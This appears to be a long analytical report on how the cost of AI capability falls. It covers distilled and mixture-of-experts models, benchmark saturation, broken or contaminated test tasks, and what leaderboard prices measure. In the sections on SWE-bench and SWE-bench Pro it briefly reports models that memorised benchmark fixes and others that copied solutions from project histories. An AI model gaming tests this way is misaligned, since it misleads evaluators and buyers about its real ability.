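Zhu's 1.7-fold fall describes every listing on the market, while Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall describes only the cheapest way to reach a score, so both can be right. If one provider releases a model that matches its rivals' scores at a tenth of their price, the frontier falls tenfold at once, but the average of hundreds of listings barely moves. Weighting models by usage also changes the estimate. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter, Zhu found a fall of about 7-fold a year when every listing counted equally and about 22-fold when heavily used models counted for more. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it shows that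 an unweighted index can miss much of what buyers gain.

Zhu says that the data can't be used to test Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall. They cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier, so most of the cheap options that drive the estimate are missing. The per-task results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though the largest yearly fall that any of Zhu's three intervals allows is about 4.3-fold (1.45 in natural logs, compared with 2.56 for a 13-fold fall).

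The estimates for the cheapest tokens are harder to reconcile. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level, which is close to Cottier's method. The price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for models above the 75th percentile. Allowing for errors in the capability estimates, the second figure could be as high as 4.3-fold, which is still less than half of Cottier's slowest rate of 9-fold.

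Part of this gap may be due to when Zhu's series began. By then, seven models were already above the higher score level and fourteen above the lower one, so the steep early falls may have been over. Token prices may also have fallen more slowly after early 2025, while cost per task kept falling because models needed fewer tokens. In Vals AI's programming-contest results, most of the savings between successive OpenAI and Anthropic models came from using fewer tokens, which fits this second explanation. Testing it properly would require monthly token counts for the same models and tasks, but Zhu had only one count per model.

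*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis' cost per task. It estimates that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and describes the decline as speeding up. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in January and June 2026. Unless the costs of old and new models come from the same tests, a faster decline could reflect the new tests rather than cheaper AI.

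## Small, distilled and mixture-of-experts models at the low-cost end

Gundlach and colleagues credited algorithmic improvements with cutting the cost of a given score about threefold a year. These improvements include shrinking a model, using only some of its parameters for each token, storing the parameters with fewer bits, and training it on a stronger model's answers. None of these techniques guarantees a low cost per task, because a model with a low price per token may use a great many tokens.

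### How the savings work

A language model's parameters are the numbers it learns during training. A dense model uses nearly all of them for every token, performing about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A dense model with 27 billion parameters therefore performs about 54 billion operations per token, a tenth of what a 270-billion-parameter dense model needs. The smaller model also needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that two models of about this size, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, each fit on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Small models mainly sacrifice knowledge, because they have fewer parameters in which to store facts.

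Mixture-of-experts models store many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. In most layers, a small network called a router picks a few blocks of parameters, the experts, for each token. Inkling, an open-weight model that the company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token. According to Raschka, 64 of its 66 layers contain 256 experts for the router to choose from and 2 that process every token. The router picks 6, so 8 of the 258 experts are active, or 3.1%. If all the experts are the same size, about 964 billion parameters belong to experts and 11 billion to the parts that every token passes through:

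$$964\times\frac{8}{258}+11\approx 41\text{ billion active parameters}$$

Inkling therefore performs about 82 billion operations per token, compared with 1,950 billion for a dense model of the same size.

Routing saves computation but not memory. The provider has to keep all 975 billion parameters in memory because the next token may use different experts. A company that serves thousands of users at once can afford that much memory more easily than someone running a model at home.

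Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and lowering the precision to 4 bits cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter. Generation also speeds up, because chips often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating with them. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so parameters have to be rounded. If those values are 0.1 apart, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.1. A developer can reduce the error by giving each small block of parameters its own scale, or by applying the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate.

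Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 Thinking this way. Willison notes that its trillion parameters take up 594 GB, down from 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2. Moonshot claims the reduction in size is lossless. Towards AI's *TAI #208* puts the 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 12B at about 6.7 GB, small enough for a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

Distillation can instead raise a small model's score without making it cheaper to run. A strong "teacher" model answers many prompts, often with its reasoning written out. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the rest. This helps because imitating a worked solution is easier than finding one by trial and error. But the student learns best what the teacher's examples cover, and it can't store as much knowledge as a large teacher.

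Large models also learn from other models' answers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data from Kimi K2.5, a model of about the same size, and other open models. Some developers object to competitors learning from their models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

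These techniques save less if the model generates more tokens. Multiplying active parameters by output tokens gives a rough measure of the computation a model needs. The table shows this measure for the April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, scaled so that the smallest value is 1.

| Model | Active parameters | Output tokens | Relative computation | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 31 billion | 7.1 million | 1.0 | 32 |
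| Gemma 4 26B A4B, reasoning | 4 billion | 73 million | 1.3 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B, reasoning | 3 billion | 100 million | 1.4 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 25 million | 3.1 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | 31 billion | 39 million | 5.5 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 27 billion | 98 million | 12.0 | 42 |

Qwen3.5 35B A3B and Gemma 4 26B A4B are mixture-of-experts models. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 35B A3B matched the score of the dense Qwen3.5 27B with less than half the computation. With reasoning, the dense model scored five points higher but used almost nine times as much computation. Gemma 4 26B A4B gained nothing from its small number of active parameters, since the dense Gemma 4 31B with reasoning turned off scored one point higher and used less computation.

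### Which designs were on the frontier in 2025

Gundlach and colleagues plotted error rates on GPQA Diamond against the cost of running the benchmark, using data up to November 2025. Open-weight models made up much of the frontier at low and middle costs, while closed models had most of the lowest error rates. An earlier Epoch AI study found that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The two findings are compatible because a model can score well below the top score and still be the cheapest way to reach a lower score.

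Gundlach and colleagues also compared dense and mixture-of-experts designs among the open-weight models. Dense models were the most cost-efficient at the lowest costs, where accuracy was also lowest. Their error rate levelled off at about 40%, and mixtures of experts made up much of the frontier at higher costs and lower error rates. The researchers suggest that each expert needs a minimum size to be useful, so dividing up a small model may leave its experts too small. Routing also adds overhead, such as balancing work between experts and moving data between chips, which is a greater disadvantage at small scale.

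They don't conclude that routing caused the difference. The mixtures in their data were often newer, and may have had better training data, methods or settings. Isolating the effect of routing would require training a dense model and a mixture on the same data with the same amount of computation. Their caution looks right given later results. In April 2026, the dense Qwen3.5 27B scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, an error rate of 14%. The 40% plateau therefore reflected the dense models available in 2025, not a limit of the dense design.

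### Removing one class of model

To find out which models matter, Erol and colleagues removed one whole class at a time and recalculated the lowest cost-of-pass, the cost of a correct answer. Their data covered ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025:

- lightweight models, which cost less than $1 per million tokens (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B);
- large models (Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o);
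- reasoning models (o1-mini, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1).

For each problem, they found the cheapest way to get a correct answer from any model or from a human expert. They averaged these costs over all the problems in a dataset to get *V*, and measured the contribution of a class as

$$\text{contribution}=\frac{V_{\text{without}}-V_{\text{with}}}{V_{\text{without}}}$$

A contribution of 50% means that removing the class would double the cost.

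| Task | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.4% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| BBQ (questions that test for stereotyping) | 75.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 33.7% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 2.9% | 0.1% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 81.0% |

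Two-digit addition would have cost about 15 times as much without lightweight models. AIME problems would have cost about five times as much without reasoning models, but almost the same without lightweight ones. GPQA Diamond was the only benchmark where all three classes substantially lowered the cost.

The cost of the human expert explains much of the result on hard tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the only model, an average AIME problem cost $10.67, mostly because people had to solve the problems it couldn't. With o3-mini, it cost $2.03. A model that cuts the price of an easy answer from one cent to a tenth of a cent barely changes totals this large. The 0.2% therefore means that lightweight models solved almost nothing on AIME that other models couldn't, but it is weak evidence of how much they could save on easier problems. The method also assumes that a buyer knows in advance which model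 is cheapest for each problem.

Erol and colleagues also tested whether repetition could make up for a weaker model. Taking a majority vote over three or four answers didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six datasets for lightweight and large models. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens it needed and then stay within that budget cut the cost by half on GPQA Diamond and by two-thirds on GSM8K, but by only 0.2% on MATH 500.

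### The low-cost end in late 2026

By 2026, many cheap models could reason, so Erol's three classes no longer described the market well. The table gives scores under version 5 of the Intelligence Index. A dash means the sources named here give no figure.

| Model | Parameters, total | Active per token | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | — | — | 37 | $2.39 |
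| Muse Ember (max) | — | — | 36 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | — | — | 28 | — |
| Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 | $3.53 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 20 | — |
| Inkling (xhigh) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 12 | — |
| Muse Glimmer (high) | 30 billion | 30 billion | 6 | — |

Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November, scores only a point below the company's older flagship, Muse Spark 1.3, at one-seventeenth of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) gives both models' costs, which are Meta's own estimates.

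Qwen3.8 27B is small enough to run on one chip, yet it costs 25 times as much per task as Ember and scores 16 points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the whole index took 9.87 billion input tokens and 128 million output tokens. Even if every input token came from the cache, at $0.10 per million, the input would cost $987 and the output $384. At Ember's prices, the same tokens would cost about $39 and $64. Ember's lower token prices therefore explain at most a 13-fold difference in cost, so it probably also used fewer tokens.

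Lower effort settings help Qwen3.8 27B only a little. Its score falls from 20 to 16 at low effort and to 10 without reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (Low) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 77 million output tokens at low effort, 40% fewer than at the highest setting, but output was the smaller part of the cost.

Active parameters are a poor guide to cost for the same reason. In late summer, under an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* listed the Qwen model, which has only 3 billion active parameters, at $0.24 per task without reasoning. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task and scored more than twice as high as the Qwen model, even when the Qwen model used reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has about 13 billion active parameters, yet it cost under three cents per task at the end of July. It is a mixture-of-experts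 model with low-precision weights. Willison lists it at 304 billion parameters and 167 GB, which works out to 4.4 bits per parameter.

Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, a newer design that reuses parameters within a single token. Raschka explains in *LLM Architecture Gallery* that the model has 24 distinct layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for 48 layer applications per token. Each token uses 3.4 billion distinct parameters but requires as much computation as 5.4 billion used once each. The model matches Qwen3.8 27B's score with about a fifth of the computation per token. It is on Artificial Analysis' frontier for score against active parameters, but a chart that counts each parameter once understates the computation a looped model needs.

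The newest DeepSeek and Gemini models are harder to place relative to the frontier. Artificial Analysis names DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen among the fastest models of late November, but its summary gives no cost per task for either. Results from other leaderboards don't settle where they belong, since a model's relative cost can depend on the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, was very cheap on Arena's chat tasks but expensive on SWE-bench Verified.

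The balance between open and closed models also seems to have changed. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that three large open-weight models offered comparable intelligence to leading closed ones for between a sixth and a half of the price. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.1 Terra improved on its predecessor for less than a third of the cost. In November, two closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, occupied most of the cost-per-task frontier. An open-weight licence alone no longer put a model on the frontier, though this doesn't strictly reverse what Gundlach and colleagues found, because they used GPQA Diamond and the newer index consists largely of agent tasks.

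### Knowledge, reasoning and agent work

Small models have improved much less at recalling facts than at reasoning. AA-Omniscience measures recall as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so scores can be negative. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 (medium effort) both scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, but Qwen scored −42 on AA-Omniscience and GPT-5 scored −10. Qwen did better on a separate index of agent tasks, scoring 55 to GPT-5's 46. Artificial Analysis concluded that small models can't close the knowledge gap through reasoning effort alone, which makes sense, because reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact that the model never stored.

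Small models appeared more knowledgeable on older tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the smallest model to score above 60% had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, according to Scientific American. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the right option or ruling out the others, whereas AA-Omniscience requires it to produce the fact.

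Two models from Thinking Machines make a closer comparison because they share an architecture. Inkling Small has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and scored 40 on the summer version of the index, compared with 41 for Inkling. It did slightly better than Inkling on GPQA Diamond (89% to 87%) and Humanity's Last Exam (32% to 30%), as The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports, but worse on agent tasks and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 40% for Inkling, and called this typical of models with fewer total parameters. This suggests that a large mixture's inactive experts still store useful knowledge.

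Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer (High) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* compares two models that differ much more in size. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 83% | 77% |
| Code for scientific problems (SciCode) | 45% | 47% |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 22% | 32% |
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience) | −33 | 2 |
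| Business projects (AA-Briefcase, Elo) | 477 | 832 |
| Workflows across business apps (AutomationBench-AA) | 7% | 5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 1% | 1% |

Glimmer keeps up when the necessary information is in the prompt, as with long documents. It falls far behind on factual recall and on AA-Briefcase's large business projects. The two models are about equal on shorter business workflows, and neither can do the command-line tasks. Agentic tasks therefore vary too much to show a single pattern by model size.

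A higher AA-Omniscience score doesn't always mean more knowledge. Muse Spark 1.1's score rose from 4 to 18 even though its accuracy fell from 45% to 41%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The score rose because the model declined to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong. A small model could improve its score in the same way, which would make it safer to use without adding to its knowledge.

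Cheap models also differ in their strengths. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have equal Intelligence Index scores, but Ember leads by 37.8% to 13.9% on AutomationBench-AA. It trails by 27.2% to 34.9% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project. FrontierCode counts three times as much in the index, so the two gaps cancel out. A software company and an office that automates paperwork would have good reason to choose different models.

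### Whether small models are tuned to the tests

Small models may be especially likely to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Distillation is easiest to apply to problems with checkable answers, which many benchmarks contain. Developers also advertise small models' benchmark scores as proof that size matters less than buyers think.

Tests introduced after a model's release offer a partial check on whether it trained on the test tasks. A developer can't change weights that users have already downloaded, so an open-weight model from the summer of 2026 can't have trained on the tests Artificial Analysis introduced in October, unless the tasks were already public. The table compares scores from before and after Artificial Analysis introduced those tests. Muse Glimmer's original score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and its later score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*.

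| Model | Parameters | Summer 2026 | Version 5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 | 12 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 | 20 | 32 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | — | 62 | 37 | 25 |

Every score fell because the new tests are harder, so the useful comparison is between small and large models that started close together. Glimmer was six points behind Inkling both before and after the change, though its score went from 85% of Inkling's to half. Qwen3.8 27B stayed well ahead of Inkling, a model 36 times its size. If tuning to the old tests had raised small models' scores much more than large models' scores, Qwen should have lost most of that lead. It did fall further behind Muse Spark 1.3, but the new version also contains more long agent tasks, which are hard even for small models that weren't tuned to the old tests. Four models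 are too few to settle the question, and Raschka warns that a difference in index scores can't show which design choice or training method caused it.

This check doesn't work for Muse Ember because it came out after the version 5 tests. Its large lead on AutomationBench-AA could reflect real skill at office workflows or training aimed at similar tasks. Scores on tests newer than Ember would help tell these explanations apart.

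DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 was 8 percentage points behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but 31 points behind on ARC Prize's hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Tuning to public tasks is only one possible reason, since the benchmarks test different skills. The model's successor scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2 in October, which shows that cheap models can improve quickly on hidden puzzles too.

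Inkling 2 Small shows the sharpest contrast, nearly matching Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but scoring 70 points lower on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Training on grid puzzles could have raised its ARC-AGI-2 score without making it better at learning new rules. But the games also require hundreds of consistent decisions, so a weakness on long tasks could also explain the gap. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

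## How benchmark ceilings change the shape of the frontier

The same difference in ability between two models can produce a small score gap on one test and a large gap on another. On an easy test, the strongest models stop gaining once they reach the maximum score, while weaker ones catch up. On a very hard test, weak models stay near zero even as they improve. Both effects can look like real changes in the frontier.

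### One set of models on three tests

The invented example below has three models each year, priced at $0.02, $0.20 and $2 per task. In the first year, their abilities are 0, 1.5 and 3 logits. Each year, a new model replaces the old one at each price, with an ability 1 logit higher. All the models take three tests, with difficulties of 0, 2.5 and 5 logits. The item-response formula used for composite indices, with a slope of 1, converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a score.

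In the second year, for example, the $2 model has an ability of 4. That is 1.5 above the difficulty of the medium test, so the model scores 82% on it.

| Test | Year | $0.02 | $0.20 | $2 | Gap between $2 and $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 50% | 82% | 95% | 45 points |
| | 2 | 73% | 92% | 98% | 25 points |
| | 3 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 11 points |
| Medium | 1 | 8% | 27% | 62% | 54 points |
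| | 2 | 18% | 50% | 82% | 64 points |
| | 3 | 38% | 73% | 92% | 54 points |
| Hard | 1 | 1% | 3% | 12% | 11 points |
| | 2 | 2% | 8% | 27% | 25 points |
| | 3 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 45 points |

Cheap models seem to be catching up quickly with expensive ones on the easy test but falling further behind on the hard test. In the third year, paying 100 times as much adds 45 points on the hard test but only 11 on the easy one, where the frontier looks almost flat.

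Apparent acceleration is just as misleading here. All of these models improved at a constant rate, but the $2 models seem to speed up on the hard test, gaining 15 points and then 23, and slow down on the medium test, gaining 20 and then 10. The two-cent models seem to speed up on the medium test, gaining 10 points and then 20.

The cost of reaching a fixed score avoids this problem, because it depends only on which systems reach the score. In this example, ten times the spending adds 1.5 to ability and a year of progress adds 1. If models existed at every price in between, the cost of any given score would fall by a factor of 10^(1/1.5), or 4.6, each year on all three tests. But a small error in a score changes the estimated cost much more near the ceiling. Mistaking 97% for 98% changes it by a factor of 1.9, while mistaking 50% for 51% changes it by about 6%.

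### What logits correct

Converting the scores to logits recovers the steady progress in this example exactly, because the conversion reverses the curve that produced the scores. On the easy test, the unrounded scores of the $2 models convert to 3, 4 and 5 logits.

For real tests, the curve relating ability to score is unknown. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions whether a rise from 22% to 37% is the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95% on every benchmark. The two rises are roughly equal in logits, at 0.73 and 0.95. If the curve's shape differs between tests, Lewis argues, the scores reliably show only which model is better, and the size of the gap depends on the assumed curve.

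A gain near the ceiling, where the frontier flattens, may also be valuable to some buyers and almost worthless to others. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a per cent may count, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

Logits also magnify sampling error near the ends. If a model attempts *n* independent tasks and solves a share *p*, the standard error of the logit is approximately

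$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

For a test with 100 tasks, this gives:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 |

The difference between two models that both score about 98% has a standard error of 1 logit, which equals a year of progress in the example.

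ARC-AGI-1 neared its ceiling in 2026, when the best scores bunched between 98% and 98.5%. With 100 tasks, a score of 98% has a 95% confidence interval from about 93.0% to 99.8%, or from 2.6 to 6.0 logits. The top ARC-AGI-1 score rose by half a percentage point after early 2026, while the ARC-AGI-3 record rose from under 1% to nearly 100%.

A year earlier, ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite problem. ARC Prize's June 2025 results formed a clear frontier on ARC-AGI-1, but no system reached 9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Judging by ARC-AGI-2 alone, a buyer would have had little reason to pay for any of the systems.

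Composite scales based on item response theory are also less reliable for very hard tests. When every model scores near zero, the scores don't show whether a test is slightly too hard or far too hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that, for this reason, its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### Broken tasks lower the ceiling

The logit formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If 5% of a test's tasks reject every correct answer, a perfect model scores 95%. On a multiple-choice test, guessing also raises the lowest score a model is likely to get. With a true minimum *l* and a true maximum *u*, the adjusted logit of a score *s* is

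$$\ln\frac{s-l}{u-s}$$

With a ceiling of 95% and a minimum of zero, a rise from 90% to 94% is a gain of 1.65 logits. The ordinary logit formula gives 0.55, a third as much.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find out how many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it gave that function another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

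If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%. That looks slow against a ceiling of 100%, where it is a gain of 0.35 logits, but against the lower ceiling it is a gain of 1.25 logits.

However, GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't ask for. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training.

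That weakens the evidence for acceleration from Vals AI's leaderboard, where the top score reached 97% in September 2026. A score of 97% means solving 485 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found no flaws in only 418 of them, or 83.6%. If Vals AI used the same tests, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, or the audit may have called too many tasks impossible. The top score rose by 2.6 logits over the year, with more than half of that rise above 83.6%. The best score for five cents or less also passed 83.6% in the summer, when it rose from 74% to 93%.

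OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken (34%).

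Subtracting those shares from 100% would put the ceiling between 66% and 73%, below the score that models had already reached. One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main problem. The figure in the agent-assisted review was 4.1%. Cheating can also raise scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The share of broken tasks alone therefore doesn't give the ceiling. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

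### FrontierMath's answer keys

Experts can badly underestimate errors in a difficult test, as they did with FrontierMath. In an early review of a random sample, Epoch AI found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Later, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but cautiously assumed 10% when it estimated that 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* then reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If most of those flags were right, the 20% could have consisted largely of faulty problems.

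Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 on 12 June 2026. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Most of the problems had never been public, so keeping a test private does not protect against wrong answers in its key.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, because a model can only lose credit for problems it would otherwise have solved. Suppose a third of the keys are wrong. A model that can solve 80% of the problems then scores 53%, and one that can solve 20% scores 13%. Correcting the keys widens the gap from 40 points to 60. An earlier correction to a single problem had this effect on a small scale. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI retested every model with a score above 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved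 the corrected problem.

The order of the models doesn't change in this calculation. Similarly, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly similar. A correction of this kind may leave the same systems on the frontier but make it steeper.

Unsolvable problems can also make a score closer to the ceiling than it looks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first three tiers of the old version. If a third of those problems were unsolvable as written, the model had solved 75% of the rest.

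### Replacing a saturated test

Suppose a leaderboard in the three-test example uses the easy test for two years and then switches to the hard one. The gap between the $2 and $0.02 models goes from 45 points to 25 and back to 45. The cheap models seem to catch up and then fall behind, although the difference in ability stays at 3 logits.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions, became too easy. Inkling scored 87% on it, so no model could lead Inkling by more than 13 points. datamager considers a benchmark useless for ranking the best models once their expected scores exceed 90%, and declared GPQA Diamond "already dead" in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index in September because it was saturated. Under version 5 of the index, which consists of harder tests, Inkling scores 12 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 50. Some of that 38-point gap reflects different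 skills, but no model could have led Inkling by that much on GPQA Diamond.

Evaluators choose new tests partly to spread out the best models' scores. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis said that two of its new evaluations "better separate frontier models". The new tests' greater difficulty probably helps explain why several cheaper models lost more points in that update than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did.

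Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt, the physics benchmark in its Intelligence Index, having removed 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. Suppose one model solves 56 of the 70 and another solves 42, and both solve all 30 of the removed problems. Their scores are 80% and 60% on the full set, but 65% and 30% on the remaining 40 problems, so removing problems alone widens the gap from 20 points to 35.

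Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions partly by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a few other models. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing those models with later ones, because the selection may have biased the test against them. If it did, a chart that starts with them exaggerates the progress that followed.

A harder test doesn't always widen the gap between the leading models. The January 2026 version of the Intelligence Index was much harder than the previous one, but The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top three models were still within two points of each other.

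Ceilings also can't explain every difference between tests. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are less than 0.2 logits apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 4.6 logits apart on ARC-AGI-3. Both scored below 84% on ARC-AGI-2, too far from 100% for a ceiling to hide a gap that large, so the tests must differ in more than difficulty.

### Limits inside the scoring formula

An index can create its own floor and ceiling when it converts results into scores. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, has ratings with no natural maximum. When Artificial Analysis converts them into index scores, it limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

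Every rating below 500 therefore counts as zero, including Muse Glimmer's 477, and every rating above 2,500 counts as one. A cheap model could rise from 200 to 477 without gaining any index points, while the same rise from 1,443 to 1,720 would add about two points to an expensive model's score.

Strict pass rules have a similar effect. GDP.pdf grades answers about professional documents against an average of about 13 criteria per task, and an answer counts in the main score only if it meets all of them. If a model meets each criterion independently with the same probability, the main score is that probability to the power 13:

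| Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% |

A 15-point gap in the share of criteria met becomes a 46-point gap in the main score. In practice, a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, which would make the effect smaller. The strict rule makes sense for a buyer who can't use a report with a mistake in it, but it gives weak models scores near the bottom of the scale. Artificial Analysis also calculates the average share of criteria met, which would show more of the weak models' progress.

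### Which scores to compare

Scores between 20% and 80% are the safest to compare. At 20% or 80%, a small gain in ability adds 64% as many points as it would at 50%, but at 95% it adds only 19% as many. The range should be narrower if an audit suggests that the ceiling is well below 100%.

One test can rarely cover a whole frontier this way. The range from 20% to 80% spans 2.8 logits, but the cheapest and most expensive models in the example are 3 logits apart, so no single test could have both in that range. A fair check for acceleration would follow cheap models on an easier test and expensive ones on a harder test, so that both groups' scores started and finished between 20% and 80%.

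Averaging several tests also helps if their difficulties vary enough. Across the three tests in the example, the average gap between the $2 and two-cent models is 37, 38 and 37 points in the three years, which correctly shows that the cheaper model is neither catching up nor falling further behind. Both models gain between 11 and 13 points every year. An index loses this advantage when its maintainers replace its easy tests with hard ones. Keeping some older tests for the cheap models would preserve it.

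Scores also need confidence intervals, especially near 0% and 100%. A model that fails all 100 tasks on a test could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and one that solves all 100 could have a true rate of about 97%. Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a model always solves half of CritPt's 40 hard problems and never solves the rest, then even after a thousand attempts at each problem, its score has a standard error of 8 points as an estimate of its ability on similar problems.

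## What the dollar figures on leaderboards do and do not measure

A leaderboard's cost per task estimates what a customer would pay at list prices. It does not measure the provider's cost of serving the task or the amount of computation the task takes. If a provider halves a model's prices, the model moves as far left on the chart as it would if it had become twice as efficient.

### Price, serving cost and computation

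Suppose a task takes *F* arithmetic operations, the provider spends *K* dollars to serve it, and the customer pays *P* dollars. Then

$$P=F\times\frac{K}{F}\times\frac{P}{K}$$

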